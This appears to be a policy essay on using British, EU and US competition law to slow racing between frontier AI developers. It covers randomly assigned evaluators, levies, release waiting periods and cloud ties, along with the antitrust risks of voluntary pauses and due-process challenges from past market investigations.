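The remedy is more promising for business customers than for households. In the closest precedents, few people looked at the banks' published scores or the warranty website, but a large company's purchasing department could write a minimum score into its contracts.

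### An evaluator that the developer does not choose

Outside evaluation can also address harm to third parties, because the authority decides what to test and could include the pathogen test that no law firm would pay for. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

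An AI order should avoid a weakness of the British audit order, which made companies choose an auditor more often but left the choice with them. The authority could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each model at random, and pay a fixed fee from a common fund. Taking the choice away from developers probably matters more than changing who pays, because evaluators would still compete to be lenient if the authority paid but the developer chose.

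Good evidence for this design comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists led by Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Evaluations of AI models would be harder to check than pollution readings, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

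A developer could still give the evaluator too little time or access, or change the model after the test. It could also describe a new model as an update to one that had already passed. Evaluators might go easy on a developer they hoped to work for later.

The cost of evaluations could favour large developers. A company with billions in sales can easily pay for a £5 million evaluation, but a small one may not be able to. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. An authority could reduce the disadvantage to small developers by funding the evaluations through a levy that rises with a developer's size.

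### A levy to fund evaluation

A levy would address underinvestment in testing. Better tests help every developer and the public, so each developer has a reason to let others pay for them. A levy of 0.5% on annual UK sales would raise £20 million from a developer that sold £4 billion of AI services there.

Among market remedies, open banking is the nearest precedent for a levy on AI developers, because the largest banks had to pay for common technical standards. The financial regulator, the FCA, is also funded by fees from the firms it regulates. A levy on AI developers would probably need its own legislation, since British law does not let a public body raise taxes without clear authority from Parliament.

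Developers could avoid a levy on sales by booking their sales abroad, or by giving a model away and earning money from something else. They could also cut their own testing budgets. A developer that used to spend £30 million on evaluation might pay a £20 million levy and then spend only £10 million itself, leaving total spending on evaluation unchanged. The levy money might still do more good if independent bodies spent it.

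A flat levy would not slow a race, because a developer would pay the same amount after three weeks of testing as after eight. The authority would have to charge developers more if they skipped tests. In the example where two developers both skip evaluation, a charge of more than 3 for skipping would make evaluation the better choice whatever the rival did.

### A waiting period before release

A minimum interval between finishing a model and releasing it would address racing most directly. Suppose one developer finishes a model on 1 March, its rival finishes on 15 March, and a full evaluation takes eight weeks. If only the first developer evaluates its model, the rival can release on 15 March, six weeks before the first developer's release on 26 April. If both must wait eight weeks, the first developer can evaluate fully and still release first, because the rival cannot release until 10 May.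 A developer that skipped the evaluation would still save money, but it could not release any sooner.

But the developers will still race to finish, and they may save time during training by cutting the safety work that belongs there. The rule also doesn't require anyone to use the eight weeks for testing, so it would work better alongside an outside evaluation.

The obvious way to evade the rule is to declare a model finished, start the clock and keep improving it. To prevent this, the authority could require the model's digital fingerprint at release to match one taken at the start. But a developer that fixed a dangerous flaw in week seven would then have to restart the clock, unless an evaluator could approve the fix.

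Developers could also use the model internally while they waited, perhaps to build its successor. Amodei has proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI building the next AI, and Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter.

Delaying a model's release can also harm the public. A model that finds flaws in software can help hospitals protect their computers, so a delay leaves them exposed for longer. The authority could let hospitals use the model early, but every exception for selected users gives developers a reason to present an ordinary launch as a limited preview.

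No earlier market remedy closely resembles a release interval. The nearest may be the ban on selling payment protection insurance at the same time as a loan. That ban separated the two sales so that customers could shop around, whereas a release interval would give evaluators time to examine models.

### Weaker ties with cloud companies

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A developer that depends on one supplier may find it hard to refuse if that supplier wants to put a new model in its own products by a certain date. A supplier that also sells its own models may have reasons to favour them.

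An order could ban exclusive cloud contracts, limit a cloud company's stake in a developer, or make one company run its cloud and AI businesses separately. The second remedy resembles the BAA break-up, and the third resembles the separate management that German law allows. All three address weak competition between suppliers. They would reduce racing between developers only if pressure from cloud suppliers was causing it, and no public evidence seems to establish that.

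It is not yet settled whether such ties are lawful under the ordinary prohibitions. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A California judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A claim can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the tie is harmful.

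If a regulator banned exclusive contracts between AI developers and cloud companies, the companies could preserve the tie in other ways, such as large discounts or minimum spending commitments. Even a successful ban might make the market less safe, because a single cloud company can see a developer's whole training run, while four suppliers sharing the work would each see only part of it. Separating a developer's own safety evaluators from its sales managers would be cheaper and more clearly connected to safety.

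### Why developers cannot simply agree

Developers that want a slower race could in theory agree on eight weeks of testing without being ordered to, but their agreement might be an unlawful cartel.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause may be illegal under US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because the developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

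The legal risk depends partly on how much the developers commit to. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A formal contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, though one developer's failed test would still stop another's product.

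A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify and check on each other, and punish anyone who cheats, but those steps also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement. Courts also will not enforce an unlawful agreement, so a developer that kept its promise could not sue a rival that broke it.

A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The US Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that when losing defendants can owe three times the damage.

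EU law is broadly similar. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies, from sharing out "windfall" profits to helping each other in order to calm a race. Hua and Belfield conclude that several could infringe Article 101, the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

Article 101 exempts agreements that bring improvements, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition. This exemption could help AI developers that agree to a delay. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement between washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit to society. But buyers of the washing machines also saved electricity, while buyers of an AI model would get much less from a delay that protected other people from a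 pathogen.

British law has almost the same ban and exemption. Under its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the CMA counts benefits to everyone in the UK, including people who never buy the product, when companies cooperate to fight climate change. An equivalent rule for AI safety would help developers considerably.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

The legal risk became public in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to cooperate on a slower pace. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), he asked the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but disagreed about the waiver, saying "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris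 Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They hope to represent the companies' paying subscribers nationwide, who they argue would get less for their money.

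The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance. They cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not argue that the safety worries are fake.

It is hard for the plaintiffs to prove an agreement. An executive can legally praise a rival's essay, just as a petrol station can legally follow another's price. The weeks of private talks help the plaintiffs more, but developers can discuss how to test models without agreeing to delay them. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

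Officials have been sceptical of the companies' request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions so that they can agree on limits themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. The companies could reply that legislation is slow and that they need to talk in the meantime. Some senators were sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust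 exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes antitrust experts' anonymous answers to a question about such agreements. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, saying the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

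One expert objected that weighing safety against competition is beyond competition authorities' remit and expertise. This objection would apply at least as strongly if an authority used a market investigation to order a delay.

American companies have less guidance on cooperating with competitors than they used to. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines at the end of its term, and the two agencies began consulting on new ones in February 2026. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law still leaves companies more room for safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests.

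### What a binding order changes

An order that binds every developer can remove most of this risk, because developers who obey it have not made an agreement with each other. The main legal systems all recognise some version of this:

| | A voluntary agreement to wait | A wait that the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| UK | may breach the ban on restrictive agreements, unless exempt | excluded from the ban by Schedule 3 to the Competition Act 1998 |
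| EU | may breach Article 101, unless exempt | no breach if the law leaves companies no choice |
| US | may breach Section 1 | no conspiracy if federal law requires it; a foreign order gives weaker protection |

Paragraph 5 of Schedule 3 exempts an agreement from the British ban to the extent that companies make it to comply with a legal requirement. It protects a dominant company's conduct on the same condition. A requirement that the CMA imposes under the Enterprise Act should count as a legal requirement. An undertaking is less certain to count, because the developer chose to offer it.

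Developers are protected only "to the extent" that an order requires their conduct. If an order required them to wait eight weeks and they agreed among themselves to wait twelve, the extra four would have no protection. The authority should therefore set the waiting period itself after hearing from each developer separately. It could then see every developer's testing schedule without the developers having to show their plans to each other.

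The EU courts apply a similar rule. In the 1997 Ladbroke case, the Court of Justice held that the prohibitions cover conduct that national law merely encourages, but not conduct that it requires. Companies can lose this protection if the national law itself conflicts with EU competition law. An authority can then refuse to apply the national law, and companies that keep following it may face penalties.

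Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution in the US, because obeying a binding legal duty "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". A British order would be a less reliable defence in an American court. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed the conduct for which American plaintiffs were suing them. The Supreme Court found no conflict, since British law did not require the conduct. Developers would have a better defence if a British order required their conduct, but probably only for what they did in Britain. If several also delayed their American releases, each should be able to show that it made that decision independently.

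The subscribers' case fits this distinction. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they object to rivals setting the pace among themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Britain also has an option between a private agreement and an order. Under paragraph 7 of Schedule 3, a minister can exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could cooperate on food supplies during the pandemic. Constantin writes that in Europe the developers have nobody to ask for a waiver, but in Britain they could ask the business minister. An exclusion would permit cooperation but not require it, so any developer could refuse to join, or could leave when the agreement became inconvenient.

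### More competition may mean more racing

An authority investigating AI might easily choose the wrong remedy, because its usual aim is to help new firms compete. It might order a leading developer to share its data, make cloud companies reserve computing power for newcomers, or require access to a model's weights. Such orders are good for customers in most markets, but when developers are racing to build frontier AI, they help more of them catch up with the leaders.

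In Gan's model, adding developers makes each of them less willing to accept a delay. Forced sharing can also narrow a leader's advantage without adding any developers. A developer that is a year ahead can spend eight weeks on testing and stay ahead. If an order cuts its lead to a month, a rival could overtake it during the same tests.

Developers should be able to share accident reports, or tests that anyone can run, without helping followers build a more capable model. But it is not always clear what is safe to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer, began partly as safety research but also helped make chatbots a commercial success.

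An order to share model weights deserves the most caution because it is harder to reverse than an order to share access to bus stations. An authority can end the sharing, but it cannot erase what a company has learned from a rival's model or recover every copy if someone steals the weights.

### The case against leaving a few developers in charge

Having fewer developers would not always make AI safer. If one company supplied the AI in most banks and hospitals, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. The company might also become so important to the economy that the government hesitated to enforce safety rules against it. Customers who disliked its safety record would have no other supplier to switch to.

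Competition can also give developers a reason to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but describes Anthropic's strategy as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Rivals also have a motive to find and publicise each other's mistakes, although they may keep quiet about weaknesses they share.

Safety remedies can themselves cause market concentration. Rich companies can more easily bear expensive evaluations and long waits, and if today's leaders help write the rules, they may choose ones that newcomers cannot meet. An authority could reduce this danger by applying its orders only to models above a certain level of capability and charging smaller developers less. But it should not exempt a very dangerous model just because its developer is small.

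The two concerns conflict less if the authority increases competition somewhere other than the frontier. Thousands of companies build products on models they did not train. Helping them switch between models would give them more bargaining power without adding another developer to the race. They could also leave a careless developer more easily, if they could tell which developers were careless.

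## Due-process objections and the replies to them

A developer that received one of these orders would probably go to court and invoke due process, the fair treatment a state owes people before taking something from them. Firms in other industries have already made most of the likely complaints about market investigations, and some won.

### No rule to follow in advance

A developer planning next year's training run can't look up how much testing will be enough to avoid intervention by the authority. Being careful may not prevent it either, because an order can bind careful developers along with careless ones.

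In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a law must be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary. British courts had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, and the newspaper argued that the law of contempt was too vague. The court accepted that nobody can have absolute certainty and found the law clear enough, although the newspaper won on another point.

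A market investigation statute is arguably vaguer than that, but a developer can't be fined for guessing wrong, and the order has to set out what the developer must do from then on. Until an order is made, the developer is in much the same position as any business that suspects Parliament may pass a new law.

This reply works well for a waiting period before release, but less well for an order that makes an old investment worthless, since a company cannot recover the £2 billion it spent on a data centre. An authority could give developers some warning by publishing the capability level that would concern it and the remedies it would consider first.

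### Can an authority bind a bystander?

The German fuel case raises a related problem because the companies at its centre, Argus Media and S&P Global, provide price information and do not sell fuel. They base their daily quotations on deals, offers and bids that others report voluntarily. According to Schebitz, the Bundeskartellamt wanted to know which companies and individuals supplied this information. Traders may stop reporting if they expect an authority to learn their names, so the request threatened the two companies' business.

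In April 2026 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court suspended the requests, so that neither company had to answer until the court had decided their appeals. SZA describes three doubts that the court expressed:

- The authority may have no power to issue binding information requests in this kind of case.
- Even if competition is malfunctioning, the two companies should not have to bear the remedy, because they do not trade in fuel.
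- Making them name the people who report prices to them seems disproportionate, because the protection of press sources outweighs the public interest in enforcing section 32f.

On the last point, MLex's *German court suspends information requests in wholesale fuel probe* (2026) reports that the court also thought the companies had already supplied enough anonymised data. The court applied its reasoning to the tougher version of section 32f that took effect that month, so parliament's decision to drop the contribution test did not settle who can receive an order.

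The Düsseldorf court raised these doubts in an interim ruling, which the Bundeskartellamt is trying to overturn. The court refused permission to appeal, and the authority has challenged that refusal at the Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled by early December.

Meanwhile the responsible division, which has 15 staff according to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, is concentrating on the separate ban on abusive fuel prices. n-tv's *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026) reports that in August a court in Düsseldorf confirmed that two refineries had to supply information for the authority's fuel price investigation. Unlike Argus and S&P Global, refineries sell fuel and have no press sources to protect.

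If the first doubt prevails, the Bundeskartellamt will have to rely mainly on evidence from the sector inquiry, where it does have compulsory powers. For AI, that evidence would probably describe models that developers had since replaced. Britain does not have this problem because the Enterprise Act lets the CMA demand information from any person during a market investigation.

The second doubt matters more for the choice of remedy. An authority might want cloud companies to refuse computing power to any developer that skipped an evaluation. Some cloud companies do not develop frontier models themselves, and they could use the Düsseldorf court's reasoning to object that they should not have to fix a race between other companies. The best reply is that they may be the only ones able to enforce the rule, but the authority would then have to keep the burden on them small and perhaps pay for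 it.

### Taking property from an innocent owner

A company forced to sell a business loses something it owned lawfully. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", including American companies' property in Britain. But the Convention allows a state to take property in the public interest under conditions set by law, even if the owner has done nothing wrong.

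In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a 1967 Act that let many long-term tenants buy their houses from their landlords, sometimes for far less than the market price. The trustees of the Duke of Westminster's London estate, who lost many houses this way, had complained that Parliament simply moved property from one private owner to another. The court held that such a transfer can serve the public interest, and that owners should normally receive a sum reasonably related to the property's value but have no right to the full market price in every case.

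A company that sells a business under a competition order receives whatever a buyer will pay, so it will usually do better than the Duke's trustees. The danger is that a tight deadline in a bad year will force it to accept a low price. In its first challenge, BAA complained about proportionality as well as bias, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2009) rejected the proportionality complaint.

Evaluations and waiting periods are easier to defend because the developer keeps its model and loses only some freedom over how to use it. They must still be proportionate, and the most useful British case on proportionality is about supermarkets.

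### What Tesco won

The Competition Commission spent almost two years investigating groceries. It found that some local markets had too few large stores, and it put the cost to customers at £105 million to £125 million a year. One of its remedies was a recommendation that planning authorities apply a "competition test" before allowing a new large store. Under the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Tesco plc v Competition Commission* (2009), a retailer would have passed in any of these cases:

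- it was new to the area within a ten-minute drive
- the area had at least four competing store brands
- the area had three or fewer, but the retailer would have less than 60% of the grocery sales space

Tesco accepted the Competition Commission's findings about the market and challenged only this remedy. According to the Commission's later summary, Tesco won because the Commission had not properly assessed the test's economic costs and had not looked hard enough at whether the test was effective and proportionate.

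The tribunal's reasoning about effectiveness is the part most relevant to an AI authority. Oxera's *Competition policy and remedies* (2009) quotes the tribunal's criticism that the Commission had assumed its package would remove all the harm to customers. But the planning test could improve a local market only when somebody wanted to build there, which might take many years. If it had fixed a tenth of the affected markets each year, for example, the benefit in the first year would have been about £12 million, rather than the full benefit of about £120 million.

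An order on AI testing could fail in the same way. Suppose the authority counts all the harm that today's models might do as the benefit of its order. If it issues the order 18 months later, developers will already have released those models, and the order can prevent only harm from their successors.

The tribunal also expected a deeper investigation where a remedy is more intrusive or its effects are less certain. That principle favours starting with a mild order, but it creates a difficulty for AI because nobody has tried these remedies, so their effects are all uncertain.

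After Tesco's victory, the Commission recommended the planning test again. It had promised to reach a new decision within six months if it got the question back, according to an order of the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2009). When it did the missing analysis, it concluded that the test's benefits would substantially outweigh its costs.

### Investigator and judge

Officials who have persuaded their colleagues to open a long and expensive case may not want to admit that nothing was wrong. This can affect the judgement of even honest officials, which is why many legal systems separate the person who accuses from the person who decides.

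BAA's litigation is the leading British case on bias in a market investigation, though it concerned a panel member's outside interest. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Competition Commission v BAA Limited* (2010), Peter Moizer, an accounting professor, was one of the Commission's six panel members and had advised Greater Manchester's public pension fund since 1987. The ten local councils whose members managed the fund also owned the company that ran Manchester Airport. That company gave evidence to the panel and was interested in buying airports from BAA.

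On 2 December 2008 somebody at the fund telephoned Moizer about investing in an airport, and he quickly ended the call. The fund was considering joining the Manchester company's bid for Gatwick. Moizer stayed on the panel but took no part in matters about the Gatwick sale from 20 January. He formally stood down on 3 March 2009, 16 days before the Commission published its report.

BAA never accused Moizer of actual bias. Under British law, it is enough that a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, because actual bias is so hard to prove. The tribunal thought such an observer would have seen that possibility from October 2007, and quashed the findings about BAA's ownership of the airports.

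The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Moizer's only client before the telephone call was the fund, whose managers had to act for its pensioners, not the councils. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, the court found that in the months after the call the other five members and the final decision were untainted, whether or not Moizer was. The court restored the report in October 2010, 19 months after its publication.

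This kind of conflict would be worse in AI. People who understand how to test frontier models often have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or hope to evaluate its next model. An authority that excluded all of them would leave its panel with little expertise. It could instead let them advise the panel in writing but not vote, and let developers read and criticise the advice.

Concerns about bias can also lead a court to overturn a decision years later. In August 2025 the Düsseldorf court overturned a 2022 Bundeskartellamt abuse decision against Lufthansa on those grounds, according to DLA Piper's *German Cartel Office decision overturned on bias concerns* (2025). The decision would have required the airline to keep special pricing arrangements with a competitor.

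### Britain's panels and the plan to replace them

Britain used to answer the structural complaint by splitting the roles between two authorities. The Office of Fair Trading referred markets, and the Competition Commission decided the cases. The two merged into the CMA in 2014, and an independent panel now decides each case to keep the roles apart. Panel members are not on the CMA's permanent staff, but they rely on staff to gather and analyse the evidence.

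The government's January 2026 consultation proposed replacing the panels with committees of the CMA's board. This could make decisions faster and more consistent, and ministers and Parliament would know whom to hold responsible. But the board would then both open a case and decide it.

The best defence of the plan is that a committee can exclude anyone who voted to open the case. This helps a little, but the remaining members would still be judging a decision by close colleagues with whom they set the CMA's priorities. The pressure to support that decision could be considerable in an AI case, because a board that had publicly warned of a catastrophe would be embarrassed to conclude two years later that developers were testing enough.

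Keeping the panels would add almost no delay, because the CMA can appoint one while its staff prepare the case. They are the least burdensome safeguard considered here, so it's odd to remove them from a system that already worries companies.

### Evidence that the firm cannot see

An authority that studies a whole market collects confidential information from every company in it. To prove that one hospital charges more than another, for example, it needs both hospitals' prices, but it cannot simply show each hospital the other's prices. If a hospital can't see the comparison, it has no way to check it for mistakes.

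The private healthcare investigation led to two disputes over access to evidence. In one, the Competition Commission let the hospital companies' advisers inspect confidential data in 2013, but only in a secure room and under strict limits on how they could use it. BMI Healthcare and others complained that they could not respond properly, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed that the restrictions were unfair.

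The second dispute was more serious. In its final report in April 2014, the CMA required HCA, an American hospital company, to sell one or two of its hospitals in central London. An important part of the evidence was a statistical comparison of the prices that insurers paid to HCA and to a rival. After the report, HCA's economists obtained fuller access to the data and found errors in the analysis. The CMA accepted that it had to reconsider its decision, and the tribunal quashed it.

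HCA argued that a new panel should reconsider the case because the old one had already made up its mind. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 2015. In September 2016 the CMA concluded that forcing HCA to sell hospitals would be disproportionate and dropped the plan. This is good evidence that a panel can change its mind, and even better evidence for letting companies check the figures, since without HCA's challenge the sale might have gone ahead on a faulty calculation.

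The usual solution is a confidentiality ring, a small group of outside lawyers and economists who may see the secret evidence but may not share it with their client. If the CMA had given HCA's advisers proper access before it decided, it could have corrected the errors then and perhaps avoided more than two further years of work.

### Should a court ask whether the order was right?

British companies can challenge a market investigation only by judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful, fair and rational. A merits appeal would let the court consider whether the decision was right and substitute its own decision.

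Companies complain that this gives the least protection to those with the most to lose. A law-abiding firm that has to sell a £400 million business cannot appeal on the merits, even though a firm fined £1 million under the ban on cartels can.

The Tesco case shows how judicial review differs from a merits appeal. Tesco filed evidence from several economists, including Jerry Hausman of MIT, but the parties hardly mentioned it at the hearing. Tesco's barrister preferred to work from the Commission's report and argue about what the Commission had failed to consider. In a merits appeal, the tribunal might have had to choose between Hausman's economics and the Commission's. The Commission had collected data on more than 14,000 stores, received about 700 submissions and held about 80 hearings. A court that reheard even part of this would need many months.

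The CMA defended judicial review when Parliament debated the digital markets regime in 2023. Large technology companies wanted merits appeals, but the CMA argued that these would be slow and would make inquiries adversarial from the start. Parliament allowed merits appeals against fines but kept judicial review for most other decisions under that regime.

Human-rights law mostly supports the CMA. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a farmer had to demolish two buildings after losing an appeal to a planning inspector who was not fully independent of the government. The farmer could then go to the High Court only on points of law. The European Court of Human Rights considered this limited review sufficient because planning is a specialised field and the inspector had followed a fair procedure. The argument depends on that fair procedure, so companies will have a stronger claim to a fuller appeal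 if the CMA loses its independent panels.

Judicial review does have teeth. By the end of 2009 the Commission had lost three important challenges to its remedies, in what some people called its *annus horribilis*, according to Mondaq's *The Tricky Problem of Professor Moizer and Apparent Bias* (2010). The main British challenges, including those three, turned out like this:

| Market | Complaint | Result in court | What happened next |
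|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | costs and effectiveness of the planning test not properly assessed | Tesco won in 2009 | the Commission recommended the test again |
| Payment protection insurance | customers' lost convenience ignored | Barclays won in 2009 | the ban on selling it with the loan survived |
| Airports | apparent bias | BAA won in 2009 and lost in 2010 | the sales went ahead |
| Airports, second challenge | selling Stansted no longer justified | BAA lost twice in 2012 | BAA sold Stansted |
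| Private healthcare | faulty evidence and too little access to it | HCA won in 2014 | the CMA dropped the forced sale |
| Mobile browsers and cloud gaming | CMA opened the case too late | Apple won and then lost in 2023 | the investigation resumed |

The table omits several less prominent challenges that failed, so it does not show companies' overall success rate. In all but one of the six cases it lists, the authority eventually got the outcome it wanted or was able to continue. Critics can take this as a sign that winning in court achieves little. But the courts were reviewing how the authorities had reached their decisions, and an authority that corrects its faulty reasoning may well find sound grounds for the same remedy.

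Apple's case suggests that legal challenges could also delay investigations into AI developers. It concerned only whether the CMA had missed a statutory deadline, yet it stopped the investigation for most of a year.

German companies object instead to the April 2026 change that merged the finding and the remedy into one decision. The German wholesalers' association said this would considerably shorten effective legal protection (BGA, 2026).

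### The American objections

Most frontier developers are American, and their lawyers think first of the US Constitution. It would limit any American version of the power, though it does not bind the CMA or the Bundeskartellamt. Congress would also have to grant the power clearly, because the Supreme Court has become reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old statutes.

American courts generally allow agencies to both investigate and decide cases. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and was about to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that combining these roles does not by itself violate due process. A challenger must show a specific reason to think the board's members cannot be fair.

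The court has since become stricter about penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to fine a defendant for fraud, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. An order that only governs future testing looks different from a fine for fraud, but an agency also needs a way to punish developers that ignore its orders, and it might have to seek those penalties in court. *Axon v. FTC* (2023) lets companies take constitutional complaints about an agency's structure straight to a federal court, which could delay an investigation before it has found anything.

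The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The closest precedent for a no-fault break-up comes from Hawaii, where a few landowners held most of the private land and many people could only rent the land under their homes. The state forced landowners to sell to their tenants at a fair price. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent and called the regulation of oligopoly "a classic exercise of a State's police powers". A state can therefore break up concentrated ownership without proving fault, but it must ensure the owners receive fair value.

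Publishing test results could also be a taking, because trade secrets can be property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the government. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep them secret when Monsanto submitted them, but not if Monsanto already knew that the law allowed disclosure. An agency should therefore announce what it will publish before developers hand over their results.

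Vagueness is a further risk. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), the Supreme Court threw out fines under a law that made companies work out what prices would have been in a normally competitive market. An order that required eight weeks of testing from next January would not invite the same objection, but a law would if it fined developers for testing less than they would have if they were not racing each other.

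### A catastrophe that has not happened

All the British cases concerned harm that the authority could at least try to measure, such as high prices or poor service. The worst harm from frontier AI may never have happened before, so the evidence for it consists largely of forecasts. This raises the question of whether an authority should be allowed to act on weaker proof.

Precaution is attractive when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of preventing it. Suppose that an order would cost £2 billion, and that without it a model might cause a disaster costing £50 billion. If the order would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth making whenever the chance of disaster is above 4%. An authority that had to show that the disaster was more likely than not would be unable to make the order when the chance was between 4% and 50%, even though the order would be worth its cost.

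But the result depends heavily on how well the order works. If the order would prevent only one such disaster in ten, its expected benefit is a tenth as large, and the chance of disaster has to be above 40% to justify it. The arithmetic is also easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any order.

Courts have dealt with this problem by distinguishing between the size of a risk and the proof that it exists. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that would have cut the legal workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. It did so because the regulator had not first found that the old limit left workers at significant risk. The leading opinion required the regulator to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but allowed it to use cautious assumptions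 and to act before deaths occurred.

European law gives regulators somewhat more room to act early. In 1998 the EU banned the use of virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to make farm animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. Pfizer sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the EU could act before it had full proof, but only after a proper scientific assessment and not on a purely hypothetical risk. It also stressed that scientists advise, while politically accountable institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. A panel of competition experts would have a weak claim to make that decision unless Parliament had already set the acceptable level of risk.

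British judges have made a similar distinction in national security cases. In *Rehman* (2001), which concerned a deportation, Lord Slynn explained that if the government relies on specific past acts, fairness requires it to prove them on the ordinary civil standard, but that the danger somebody poses in future is a matter of judgement on all the material. Courts may defer less to a competition authority than to a home secretary, but the distinction suits AI well because it separates facts an authority can check, such as whether a developer dropped a test, from forecasts of what criminals would do with the model.

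Precaution justifies acting to prevent an unlikely disaster, but the facts behind the forecast still need careful proof. Lowering the standard of proof for those facts would also remove the authority's main incentive to run the tests that could settle them.

### Secret evidence and mistakes in both directions

Secrecy is a harder problem in AI than in healthcare. If an evaluator found that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, publishing the details might cause the catastrophe. Other evidence would include rivals' unreleased models, and perhaps government intelligence that even members of a confidentiality ring could not see.

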